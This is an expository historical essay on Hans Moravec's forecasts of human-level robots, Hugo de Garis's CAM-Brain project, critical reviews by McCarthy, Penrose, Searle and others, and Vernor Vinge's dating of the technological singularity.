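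Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, expected the first generation of universal robots by 2020, ten years later than he had said in 1999. He now thought it would need 10,000 MIPS, ten times his 1991 figure. He put the fourth generation at 300 million MIPS and thought it would "possibly" arrive within 50 years, or by about 2053.

### Ten million times as fast as evolution

Moravec compared engineering with evolution by matching the largest nervous systems of each period with large computers, counting one bit of memory as one neuron.

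| Animals | Neurons | First appeared (years ago) | Computers with as many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals | A few hundred | 570 million | 1940 |
| Earliest vertebrates | 100,000 | 470 million | 1955 |
| Amphibians | A few million | 370 million | 1965 |
| Apes | 20 billion | 30 million | 2000 |
| People | 100 billion | Recent | By about 2005 (a forecast) |

On this comparison, computers grew about as much in each decade as nervous systems did in each hundred million years, which makes engineering ten million times as fast. Moravec acknowledged that equating a bit with a neuron was arbitrary, but correctly added that a different exchange rate would shift the dates without changing the ratio of the two speeds. But the table shows only that memory became cheap. By his own reckoning, computers would have as many bits as a person has neurons by about 2005, yet he did not expect human-level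 robots until 2040, 35 years later.

Moravec's comparison of what robots and animals could do is more relevant. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built electronic "tortoises" that circled a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in to recharge. Moravec thought they were about as clever as bacteria. In the early 1960s a robot called the Beast wandered the corridors of Johns Hopkins University's physics laboratory and plugged itself into wall sockets, and Moravec compared it to a single-celled hunter of bacteria. By 1980 a robot cart at Stanford could cross 30 metres of obstacles in five hours, which he compared to a slug. By 2000 he considered his own mapping robots equal to guppies.

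In 2003 he turned this into a forecast. Evolution had taken about 200 million years to get from the first animals with nervous systems to brains like a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in 20 years. At that rate, robots would cover the remaining 350 million years of human ancestry in about 35 years, reaching the human level in 2038. That is 15 years earlier than the article's date for fourth-generation robots, so he evidently did not trust the ratio much.

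Moravec's comparison of robots with animals relied on his own judgment of which animals the robots matched, based partly on the speed of their computers. But a guppy also finds food, escapes predators and mates. His method also assumes that evolutionary time measures engineering difficulty. He thought people had acquired abstract reasoning in 100,000 years, so at ten million times the speed, engineers would reproduce it in about four days. Counting the work AI researchers had done on reasoning since the 1950s does not support the assumption, because that work had already taken decades.

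Moravec also had an explanation for why technology changes so much faster than animals do, which he took from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith proposed that the first living things were clay crystals, and that some of them began making organic molecules, which eventually replaced the crystals as carriers of inherited information. He called this a genetic takeover. According to the web page *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, Moravec applied the idea to human culture at the first conference on artificial life in 1987 and published it as a chapter, *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989).

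People inherit genes, but also skills and knowledge passed on through example, language, books and machines. Culture still needs human bodies and brains. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Robots would then inherit human culture without human biology, which is why he called them the children of our minds.

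Cultural inheritance helps explain why engineering advances quickly. An engineer can copy a rival's good idea within months, whereas an animal inherits almost entirely from its parents. But the forecast was meant to show that machines will be able to reproduce and improve themselves, and calling their arrival a takeover is not evidence that it will happen.

### How much trial and error

Evolution shows that trial and error can produce a mind, but to make a forecast, Moravec also needed to show that the number of trials was feasible. He told Hanson that it must be, because evolution had needed at most about 10^18 survival experiments, "including all the failures", and engineers had already reproduced much of what evolution had achieved.

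Moravec gave no calculation, but the figure is reasonable for the direct ancestors of people and their relatives. If that population averaged a billion animals, each living for a year, 500 million years would make 5 × 10^17 lives. The figure cannot include all animals, since entomologists estimate that about 10^19 insects are alive at any moment. Moravec therefore seems to have counted the trials only in the line that reached human intelligence. That leaves out the many lines that did not, and any planets on which no intelligent life evolved. People would find themselves at the end of a successful line even if success had needed extraordinary luck, which philosophers call an observation selection effect. The number of trials in that line may therefore greatly understate how many are normally needed.

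Even 10^18 trials would be far too many for engineers to run blindly. If testing one brain-sized program took a second, a million computers would need more than 30,000 years. The selection argument therefore depends on engineers wasting far fewer trials than evolution did.

Moravec had good reasons to think they would. Engineers mostly test changes they expect to work, and they can "cheat", as he told Duch, by looking at how animals' nervous systems solve the same problem. They also don't have to solve everything at once, since evolution shows that a path of small, useful steps exists. None of this establishes how many trials remain, which is one of the quantities Hanson said a complete model would need.

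### What customers select for

A change that helps an animal survive may not appeal to customers. In the 1980s several small American companies built robots to make deliveries, clean floors and guard buildings. According to Moravec's 2003 article, the robots often cost over $50,000 and needed expert installation, and no company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. Customers would reject a robot that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs or got stuck in a corner, but he found that they would forgive one such mistake every six months. The best-selling robot of this kind, with about 3,000 sold from the late 1970s on, was the Mailmobile, which delivered office post by following an invisible line sprayed on the floor. The robots that relied on sonar and clever programming all disappeared from the market.

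By 2003 Moravec saw signs of a mass market. Sony had sold hundreds of thousands of robot dogs at over $1,000 each, and the $200 Roomba vacuum cleaner seemed to be catching on. Neither fits his scheme very well. The dogs did no chores, and the early Roombas made no map of the house and covered the floor in partly random paths. Moravec had imagined a $1,000 vacuum cleaner that learned its way around, but a cheaper and much less intelligent machine reached customers first. A market will often favour the simplest machine that does what buyers want.

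Moravec wrote that new designs, in nature and in industry, are as likely to become simpler as more complex. But simple designs face many competitors, while a design slightly more complex than any before it has none. A few of these more complex designs succeed, so the upper limit of complexity rises even if most products stay simple. By this reasoning, a company could profit from a cleverer robot even if cheap vacuum cleaners sold in large numbers. Generality can also be profitable, because a household that would never buy a hundred machines might buy one robot that does a hundred chores, much as people bought personal computers for many different tasks.

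This answer still requires somebody to pay for every stage. The failed companies of the 1980s had reached a stage where better robots worked in demonstrations but did not sell. Robotics got past that stage largely with money from elsewhere. Computers became faster because people bought them for other purposes, and DARPA paid for Moravec's mapping program from 1999 to 2003. It is more plausible that the whole computer industry, with some help from governments, would drive progress than that robot makers would fund it from their own sales.

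The journalist Jim Holt (1998) questioned the final step, from useful robots to humanlike ones, in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, his review of Moravec's book *Robot* for the magazine Lingua Franca. He asked what profit there was in a robot that could do everything a person can, when people were already complex, easily programmed machines that unskilled labour could reproduce cheaply.

The strength of this objection depends on the price of the robot. Moravec accepted it for expensive machines. He wrote in 2003 that a mobile robot's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while a supercomputer cost at least $500 an hour. If the price of computing halves every year, that fiftyfold gap closes in about six years. If it halves every 18 months, the gap closes in less than nine. After that, an employer would spend less per hour on the machine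 than on the driver.

Holt's joke also leaves out most of the cost of a worker. A person takes about twenty years to raise and educate and then expects wages, whereas a manufacturer can copy a trained robot's software for almost nothing. Moravec even predicted entire companies without human employees or investors.

Holt's question is harder to answer about generality. An employer who wants a driver needs a machine that drives, and gains nothing if it can also comfort a child or write poetry. Replacing workers one job at a time could be very profitable without producing a machine that does everything. The pursuit of profit would lead to a general machine only if one were cheaper to develop than many specialised ones, and Moravec assumed this more than he argued for it.

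### CAM-Brain: breeding circuits in hardware

Moravec used selection mostly to describe what engineers and customers do, but the Australian researcher Hugo de Garis used it literally, to evolve circuits. In 1993, at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto, he began the CAM-Brain project, which aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. The brain would first control either a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours or a household cleaning robot.

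De Garis (1996), in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, argued that nobody could design a brain that large but that people could breed one. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the best ones and repeats the process. It needs only a score for each candidate, so the circuits can become too complicated for anyone to understand. His method had four steps:

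1. The computer starts with short trails in a grid of cells. Each cell repeatedly changes its state according to fixed rules that depend on its own state and those of its neighbours. Such a grid is called a cellular automaton, and CAM stands for "cellular automata machine".
2. A sequence of instructions travels down each trail. When an instruction reaches the end, the trail grows longer, turns or splits. Where trails collide, they can form synapses, and the result is a network of artificial neurons.
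3. The computer sends signals through the network and scores how close the output comes to what the researcher wanted.
4. The genetic algorithm mutates and recombines the instruction sequences that scored best, and grows a new generation of networks from them.

De Garis evolved the sequences of instructions but wrote the rules for the cells by hand. A two-dimensional grid needed more than 11,000 rules and a three-dimensional one over 160,000. In early tests he evolved a circuit that produced a steady signal, another that oscillated at a chosen frequency, and a simple retina that measured the speed and direction of a moving line. Evolving the oscillator took a full day on an ordinary workstation.

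De Garis estimated that a workstation would need 4.6 days to breed a network of four neurons, using 100 generations of ten candidates. CAM-8, a special machine from MIT, could do it in 50 seconds. From this he calculated that ten CAM-8s could breed a million neurons in about five months, and that a hundred of the faster machines he expected by 2001 could breed a billion in about two months. He warned that these were lower bounds because they left out human thinking time and the need to add behaviours one by one. The estimates also assume that breeding a billion neurons takes no more generations than breeding four. He had no evidence for that, and the number of possible networks grows enormously with size.

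A genetic algorithm is also a slow way to improve a large network, because each trial yields only one score. The method that later trained language models calculates, for every connection in the network, whether raising or lowering its weight would improve the result. With billions of connections, this is far more efficient than making random changes and keeping the ones that help.

### From a billion neurons to 75 million

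In 1997 de Garis still expected to meet his target of a billion neurons. The abstract of a talk he gave that year, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, reports circuits of ten million neurons and a project running on time. By the end of 1998 the maximum was 40 million neurons. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) wrote in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* that the billion was "still reachable if we really want". The final machine had a capacity of about 75 million neurons, 7.5 per cent of the target. According to *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, that capacity earned it a place in the 2001 Guinness Book of World Records as the world's most complex artificial brain.

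Michael Korkin's company Genobyte built the machine in Colorado. It could breed a module of about 1,000 neurons in roughly a second, testing up to 60,000 candidates. At that rate, Moravec's 10^18 trials would still have taken about half a million years, with each trial testing only a thousand neurons. The chips were so small that signals between neurons could carry only one bit. Circuits bred in simulation included one that halved its input and another whose output followed a sine wave.

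Selection operated only inside these modules. People decided what each module should do, and they were also to design the connections that would join tens of thousands of modules into a brain, although de Garis had started from the belief that a brain was too complex to design.

*The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reposts a statement in which de Garis explained how the project ended. Starlab, a research company in Brussels, had hired him and bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. In its first building, the air conditioning was inadequate and the power often failed when the machine was switched on. The machine worked after a move, but Starlab had not paid in full, and the hardware designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month, and he reported that it did breed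 modules in a few seconds, but he did not report a finished brain or a working robot kitten.

Bankruptcy and an unpaid bill are weak evidence against evolving circuits, since nobody connected enough of them to find out what they could do. De Garis also did not present CAM-Brain as a short route to human-level intelligence. In an interview quoted in *Hugo de Garis*, he said that "real AI" would probably have to wait a decade or two, until people could scan the brain, because "our present tools are too primitive". His forecast of a billion neurons was about size, and the human brain has about a hundred times as many.

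In 2008 he tried again with a four-year project at Xiamen University in China. In *The China-Brain Project*, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues (2009) describe evolving networks that recognised objects in photographs. A shoe detector correctly rejected faces in about 95 per cent of cases. However, they chose the manufacturer's standard software over evolution to control their robot's 25 motors, although de Garis had begun with movement, using a simulated four-legged creature that walked and pecked at its food.

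Like Moravec, de Garis consistently counted on households as customers. In 1996 he expected brain building to rival the oil and car industries within twenty years, because every household would want a cleaning robot. In the China-Brain report, he expected artificial brains to be the world's biggest industry by about 2030, for much the same reason.

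## How Moravec's forecasts were received

Moravec presented his forecasts to a general audience in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998). Few reviewers disputed his arithmetic. They were more concerned with whether a computer can have a mind, whether people should be glad to be replaced, and which parts of the books were forecast and which were science fiction.

### McCarthy's report to the publisher

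In late 1986 McCarthy advised Harvard University Press on the manuscript of *Mind Children*. *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (McCarthy, 1986) contains both his letter and his notes for it. He recommended publication, mainly because the book had so many interesting ideas, though he found only some of them convincing. He called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" in his notes and, more politely, "rather well known material" in the letter.

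Ten years earlier McCarthy had told Moravec that even a billion times more processing power might not produce human-level intelligence, and he did not take this back in 1986. His "not inaccurate" applies to the speed of future computers, so it supports Moravec's dates for hardware parity but not his date for intelligent machines.

McCarthy also wanted the book to be "more frank about its wishful thinking", and the letter shows he mainly meant Moravec's ideas for building molecular-scale computers. He listed some smaller errors too, such as a wrong figure for the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices. He thought these would irritate readers but did not affect the main points.

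### Newspaper and magazine reviews

In *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, a review for The Washington Post, Perrin (1988) wrote that *Mind Children* was probably "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press". He still took the forecast seriously, because he was reviewing it alongside a sober account of Japanese industry by the journalist Frederik Schodt. One Japanese factory ran unattended at night, and a construction company had a robot that did the work of three plasterers. Perrin thought this supported the claim that robots were "gaining fast on every human ability". These examples support a much weaker claim, since engineers can arrange a factory to suit its robots, and Moravec himself wrote at length about how badly robots did elsewhere.

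Moravec's candour impressed Leithauser (1989), whose New Yorker review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, called *Mind Children* a "tonic book". Leithauser found Moravec so convincing on the difficulty of getting a robot to see and move that a truly independent robot seemed almost out of reach. He concluded that even the most outlandish predictions of such a sober writer deserved respect. Moravec's sobriety is a good reason to trust his description of robotics in the 1980s, but the difficulties he described count against an early date for human-level machines.

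In a New York Times review, reprinted in the blog post *Hans Moravec's Book*, Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for the journal Science, also thought the robotics chapters were the best part. He found some of the steps from there to humanlike robots "admittedly sketchy", but his stronger objection was that Moravec never asked whether the result was desirable. Moravec wrote little about jobs or what would happen to people's sense of purpose and dignity, and he mentioned war only in passing. Waldrop pointed out that military needs had always driven much of the research on computers and robots, and that near-human machines might first serve as soldiers and fighter planes.

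Waldrop meant this as a moral objection, but it is also relevant to the forecast date. Armies can pay far more for a machine than households can, so if they wanted humanlike machines, these could arrive well before the price of the hardware fell to the $1,000 in Moravec's forecast.

Leithauser worried more about immortality. Moravec expected people to move their minds into computers and live indefinitely, but Leithauser thought mortality shapes human life so deeply that an immortal person might not be human. He also doubted that much of the world's art would keep its meaning for people who did not expect to die.

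Moravec later wrote that among many nice reviews "an angry few" had used words like "horrific", "nightmare" and "immoral". Easton (1997) quotes this in *Moravec's Mind Age*, from the manuscript of a sequel that its first publisher cancelled. Easton reviewed books for the science fiction magazine Analog, and the anger puzzled him because his own readers had met such ideas many times. Even if the angry reviewers were right about the morality, their objection would delay the machines only if enough people acted on it to stop the research, and Moravec thought competition between countries would prevent that.

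*Robot* went into more detail about jobs, picturing the workforce as a triangle with many low-paid jobs at the bottom and a few elite ones at the top. Robots would enter at the bottom and push people upwards until no jobs were left for them. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review for the mathematicians' newspaper SIAM News, Case (2000) replied that computers were removing the middle of the triangle, the skilled production workers and middle managers. This left jobs that were either too complex for machines or not worth building a machine for. Case's version fits Moravec's paradox better than Moravec's own, because if perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning, cleaners should keep their jobs longer than many office workers. Case still agreed that most workers would probably be unemployable within 40 years, and thought this warning alone made the book worth reading.

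### Doubts about the date

Case did not believe the rest of the schedule and saw little in the history of AI to support it. Moravec had observed that long-term predictions about technology usually turn out too conservative, and Case suspected that Moravec had avoided this mistake "with room to spare".

Holt, who also objected that humanlike robots would not be profitable, had "the gravest doubts" about Moravec's date of 2040. He accepted that the hardware shortage might be temporary but considered software a bigger obstacle. Like Lenat, he thought the problem was that programs lacked common sense, so even the best medical program would prescribe penicillin for a broken bicycle. This serious objection to Moravec's date is similar to Hanson's point that knowledge might not accumulate as fast as computing power.

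Holt also cited AI's failed promises against Moravec, including the 1970 prediction in Life magazine that Minsky denied making. These failures are weaker evidence, because Moravec blamed them on slow computers and his forecast allowed decades for computers to get faster.

It is hard to establish how unusual Moravec's date seemed at the time. Denning (1990), a computer scientist at a research institute housed at NASA, wrote in *Is Thinking Computable?* that advocates of strong AI had claimed for decades that machines would do everything a person can "within one or two hundred years". By that standard, Moravec's forecast of forty or fifty years was daring. But Denning gave no source for the figure, and it does not match what Simon and Good had published in the 1960s. Denning himself forecast that in fifty years many machines would do things that people in 1990 called thinking, and that people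 would still regard them as only machines.

Easton thought nobody could predict the necessary advances with confidence while robotics was in its infancy, but that declaring them impossible was just as unreasonable. He wrote that Moravec is "not always convincing" but added, "I do not think it is possible to be more so".

In *Robots Rising*, an interview for the website frontwheeldrive, Moravec was asked what he would say to people who still did not believe him. "Just wait and see!" he answered. He said the first specialised robots should be at work in many homes by 2008, and a first generation of universal robots and the beginnings of the second should exist by 2018. Doubters could check these forecasts long before 2040, though the forecasts do not answer Holt's objection.

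### Penrose's review of *Mind Children*

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose wrote the most searching review, for The New York Review of Books in February 1990. He had just published *The Emperor's New Mind*, a book arguing that computers cannot think, and he complained that Moravec did not even mention that the matter was controversial. Penrose distinguished three positions that a reasonable person might hold:

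| Position | Could a computer do whatever a person can? | Would it be conscious? | Effect on Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI, which Moravec assumed | Yes | Yes, whether it is made of neurons, chips or cogs | None |
| John Searle's | Yes, in principle | No, computing is not enough | None |
| Penrose's own | No, because thinking depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate | No | Ordinary computers never get there |

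Only Penrose's own position contradicts Moravec's forecast of what machines will be able to do. He conceded that Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" if one accepts strong AI, and that computers could conceivably outdo people within Moravec's forty years if Searle was right. He thought that scientists knew too little about the parts of the brain for Moravec's extrapolation from the retina to be very convincing, and that forty years might be "unrealistically short". But he mainly disagreed about whether machines could ever do what Moravec forecast, and he offered no later date.

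Penrose also objected to the word "equivalent". Moravec had rated the robot control systems of the late 1980s as equal to spiders, and Penrose replied that he would like to see a robot of that size spin a web. He argued that a spider's nervous system does only what the spider needs, while computers do enormous calculations that no one would expect of a spider. A general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could therefore also do vastly more, and would have to be "enormously superior" to it.

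The objection does little to weaken Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed, because his figure for the retina assumed a general-purpose computer and so already included the extra computing power required by a machine not specially built for seeing. The objection also implies that a computer able to do everything a person can would be well beyond human level in some respects from the start, since it would do arithmetic millions of times faster.

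Penrose found Moravec's description of moving a mind into a computer "horrific". In it, a robot surgeon copies the brain into a program one layer at a time. At each stage the patient presses a button that switches the program in, feels no difference, and lets the surgeon remove the tissue. Penrose suggested that the patient might notice nothing because there was less and less of the patient left to notice, and that awareness could fade away completely whatever the computer went on to do. The button test is weak evidence that consciousness has survived, because a good enough simulation would say it felt fine either way. But Penrose's objection is about what happens to the patient, so it doesn't affect forecasts of when machines will match people.

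Penrose's main complaint about the book was that Moravec did not separate established science from "wild speculation". For example, Moravec suggested that future computers could work out every detail of the past by running the equations of physics backwards, and so bring back everyone who had ever lived. Penrose called this a total misconception, because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough. He would not have objected to such ideas if Moravec had presented them as science fiction.

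McCarthy had asked for more frankness before the book came out, and readers made similar complaints about *Robot* ten years later. In *Moravec's "Robot"* (1998), a sympathetic post to a mailing list, GBurch1 found the speculative last part a little out of place. The philosopher Colin McGinn called the last chapter "bizarre and incomprehensible" in The New York Times, a phrase Moravec quoted back in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999). Hanson thought the 1998 paper on hardware had a similar fault. He said it had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about AI, but that it read like a chapter of a popular book because Moravec did not try to answer obvious objections.

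Moravec's retina calculation doesn't depend on his speculation about resurrecting the dead, which a reader can ignore. The complaint still matters to the forecast because the step from the retina to the whole brain was also speculative, and a reader who could not tell Moravec's measurements from his guesses might easily have missed that.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose based his own position on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The argument goes like this:

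1. Suppose that a computer program proves theorems about whole numbers and never proves anything false.
2. Using Gödel's method, a mathematician can construct a statement about numbers that amounts to "this program cannot prove this statement".
3. If the program proved the statement, the statement would be false, and the program would have proved something false. So the program cannot prove it, which means that the statement is true.
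4. The mathematician can see that the statement is true, and the program can never prove it. The same goes for any other program, so mathematical understanding cannot consist of running a program.

Penrose concluded that the brain must use some physical process that computers cannot simulate. Mathematicians already know of many questions that have definite answers but that no program can answer in every case, such as whether a given program will eventually stop. If some law of physics is similarly impossible to compute, a brain could make use of it. Penrose suspected that such a law would turn up in a future theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity.

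In January 1990 Penrose's review of Moravec set off a debate on Usenet, a network of discussion groups read by many computer scientists. The moderator of the nanotechnology group, who signed himself JoSH, preferred Penrose to Searle because Penrose had made a claim that engineers could test: "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong." Lovejoy (1990), in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*, answered that people can test behaviour but cannot test consciousness or even define it. Lovejoy, who worked at the equipment maker AT&T Paradyne, also asked what law of nature would let evolution build a brain but stop engineers from using the same mechanisms. JoSH replied that Penrose had not claimed that such a law existed. Penrose allowed for artificial minds that used undiscovered physics, and denied only that existing kinds of computer could be intelligent. On this view, the arrival of human-level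 machines would depend on a discovery in physics, and forecasters could not use the price of computing to predict it.

Radford Neal of the University of Toronto described what would count as evidence for Penrose's view in *Re: Another letter to the New York Review* (1990). He chose the word problem for semigroups, which asks whether a given set of substitution rules can turn one string of symbols into another. No program can solve this problem in general. Neal thought that if Penrose could answer every example people gave him in a reasonable time, and always turned out to be right, it would be fair to conclude that his brain did something no computer could and that the laws of physics were not computable, but no mathematician has shown any such ability.

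The weakest part of Penrose's argument is the assumption that the program never proves anything false. The mathematician must know this to know that Gödel's statement is true. Otherwise, the mathematician can conclude only that the statement is true if the program is free of error, and the program can prove that too. In his post *MY review of Penrose*, JoSH (1990) called the mistake the "superhuman human" fallacy. Penrose compared the limits of machines with an ideal mathematician, but real human minds are neither complete nor consistent.

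Moravec made the same point in fiction. Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), includes a dialogue in which a robot hears the argument and goes mad. In Moravec's sequel, *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), the robot was only pretending to be mad, to humour an elderly Penrose whom the robots keep alive out of gratitude. The robot presents him with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If Penrose believes it, he believes that he is making a mistake in doing so. Everyone else can see that he would be making a mistake, so they can see that the sentence is true. By the reasoning in step 4, everyone else would have a power of understanding that Penrose lacks.

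The fictional Penrose protests that this is a trick of sloppy English and that Gödel's statements are exact. The robot answers that Penrose has never written out the exact statement for a program as complex as a robot's mind. The program would take longer than a lifetime to read, and Penrose has only given the statement a name. This is the best point in the dialogue, because nobody could check that such a program was free of errors either.

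Moravec added a real example from the 1950s, Herbert Gelernter's program for proving geometry theorems. Before attempting a proof, the program measured a diagram and gave up if the proposition looked false. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lengths look unequal, but the program was much better at finding proofs with diagrams than without them. Gelernter had given it a fallible way to judge what was probably true, which is roughly what mathematicians mean by intuition.

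AI researchers had little patience with Penrose. McCarthy complained in his *Review of Penrose book for Bulletin AMS* (1990) that Penrose ignored 40 years of AI research. Drew McDermott, who had chaired the 1984 panel on the AI boom, titled his review *Penrose is Wrong* (1995). Denning was more sympathetic and thought Penrose had made the most serious attack on strong AI he had seen.

Even if the argument were sound, it would be a poor guide to what machines can do in practice, because it shows at most that for each program there are some truths the program can't prove. Mathematicians spend little of their time on statements constructed to be unprovable by a particular program, and a machine could be better than all of them at proving ordinary theorems. Case mentions that in the 1990s a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled a conjecture in algebra that had been open for more than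 50 years.

### Searle's Chinese room

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been arguing against strong AI since 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. With these rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running the same program does nothing that the man isn't doing, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, and he concluded that running a program is not enough for having a mind.

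John Searle had no objection in principle to a conscious machine made of something other than neurons, though people often took him to mean that only neurons can be conscious. He corrected this reading in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, explaining that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes and that any other system would need the same causal powers. He argued that a program alone could not supply those powers, just as a computer simulation of a stomach cannot digest a pizza.

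In April 1999, in The New York Review of Books, Searle applied the argument to Kurzweil's second book of forecasts. He granted, for the sake of argument, all of Kurzweil's predictions about the abilities of future computers, but replied that they were irrelevant to consciousness. Deep Blue, he argued, had beaten Kasparov without knowing that its symbols stood for chess pieces. Searle accepted that such a machine could be called more intelligent than a person in the sense that it gets better results, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic, but he insisted that it had no mental life. Human-level machine intelligence is about results in this sense, so Searle's argument gives no reason to change its forecast date.

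Moravec and Kurzweil both wrote to the editors of The New York Review of Books. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil* (1999), Moravec estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need about 50,000 years of work and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. He argued that the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, and that Searle was wrong to look for it in the man's head. Kurzweil made the same argument in his letter, printed in May, writing that he understands English although none of his neurons do.

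Searle answered that the number of steps made no difference. He argued that the man has no way of getting from the symbols to what they mean, and if he can't do it, "neither can the whole computer". This assumes what Searle needed to prove, because the dispute is about whether a whole system can understand something that no part of it does. Moravec's estimate shows why people's intuitions about the room are unreliable, since nobody has experienced a conversation that lasted for geological time, but it doesn't show that the paper understands Chinese.

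In another version of the story, the man memorises the rules, so the understanding can't be attributed to the paper. McCarthy liked this version but still thought that the system as a whole understood. In his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (McCarthy, 1990), he wrote that the man would be doing what computers routinely do when they run an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. On this view, the man is only the machine on which a Chinese speaker is running.

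Not everyone in AI dismissed Searle. In *Re: letter to THE NEW YORK REVIEW concerning AI*, a Usenet post from the University of Edinburgh, Dalton (1989) complained that it was too easy to attack Searle by insisting that only behaviour matters or that consciousness is a myth.

Moravec needed his machines to be conscious because he wanted people to accept robots as their heirs and to move their own minds into computers. Waldrop believed that thought is a form of information processing, but he criticised Moravec for saying little more than that consciousness would emerge in complex systems. Penrose pointed out that if Searle was right and people followed Moravec's advice, unconscious robots would take over and there might be nobody left to experience anything.

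In the 1999 letter, Moravec offered a fuller theory. People attribute thoughts and feelings to one another, and a machine that can do this can also attribute them to itself, which he thought gives it an inner life that does not depend on outside observers. Searle had already written in his review that he could easily program a computer to print "I am conscious", and nobody would believe it. To answer this objection, Moravec would need to say which self-attributions count, and his phrase "properly constituted cognitive mechanisms" does not specify them.

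The philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised another problem. If a mind is a pattern that an observer can find in a machine's activity, then an observer with a sufficiently elaborate interpretation can also find one in the moving particles of a rock or a waterfall. Putnam gave up the theory for this reason. Moravec accepted the conclusion, and added that people would find such minds too hard to decipher, so they would not affect everyday life. Holt asked why, in that case, the robots should bother turning the universe into mind.

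## Vinge and Bostrom on machines beyond human level

Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom used Moravec's hardware figures to forecast when machines would surpass human intelligence, whereas Moravec had mostly forecast when they would match it.

### Vinge's singularity and its dates

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he traces his idea to a panel discussion in 1982. It struck him there that if machines ever equalled people, they would soon drive progress, and people could not know where it would lead. He called this the technological singularity. In January 1983 he wrote a 900-word column about it for the magazine Omni. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In it he compared the future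 beyond the singularity to the centre of a black hole, and complained that a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to hold progress back.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, but he meant that technology in general would change too fast for human affairs to continue as before. For Vinge, the singularity requires something smarter than a person, so ordinary inventions would not be enough, however fast they came.

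Vinge put dates on the event in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind.
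- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he added calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability. The thirty years in his abstract ended in 2023, but in December 2026 the end of 2030 was still four years away.

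Success is harder to define. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, so by that standard the third route had succeeded in 1993. A better test is whether greater intelligence makes progress much faster and then creates still greater intelligence in even less time, as he expected.

Vinge called the routes through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification". He thought they were probably much easier than AI, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he wanted researchers to free network users from their desks. Both happened to some extent. Kasparov promoted matches between computer-assisted players, and smartphones let people use the Internet almost anywhere. But chess programs eventually became so strong that a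 human partner added little, which suggests amplification may only be a stage on the way to machines that do better alone.

### The workshop of August 1992

Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers were as powerful as brains. He expected developing the software to take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so he thought the machines would probably arrive only once computers were substantially more powerful than brains. He did not say how much more powerful, or how long the experiments would take.

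For opinions on the hardware, he turned to a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. His account is second-hand. He cites a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, and doesn't say how many people took part. They agreed that minds can exist in things other than brains, but disagreed about how much computing a brain does:

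| Participants | How far the largest computers of 1992 fell short of the brain | Hardware parity if computing power doubled every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| A minority | Less than 1,000 times | By 2007 |
| The majority, who agreed with Moravec | Ten to forty years of progress, or roughly 100 to 100 million times | 2002–2032 |
| Another minority | Perhaps as much as 10 billion times | About 2042 |

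The majority's range may be wide partly because people had different computers in mind. Moravec had predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach parity twenty years after a $10 million one. The second minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. The fastest computers of 1992 performed roughly 10^11 operations per second. If they fell short of the brain by a factor of 10 billion, the brain would perform 10^21, far above the highest figure in Moravec's exchange with his critics.

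Vinge wrote that if this minority was right, the singularity might never come. The arithmetic alone would delay it only until about 2042, so he was also assuming that the hardware trend would stop. His window is also hard to reconcile with the majority view. If parity might come as late as 2032, and the software required computers well beyond parity, he should not have been surprised by a date in the 2040s.

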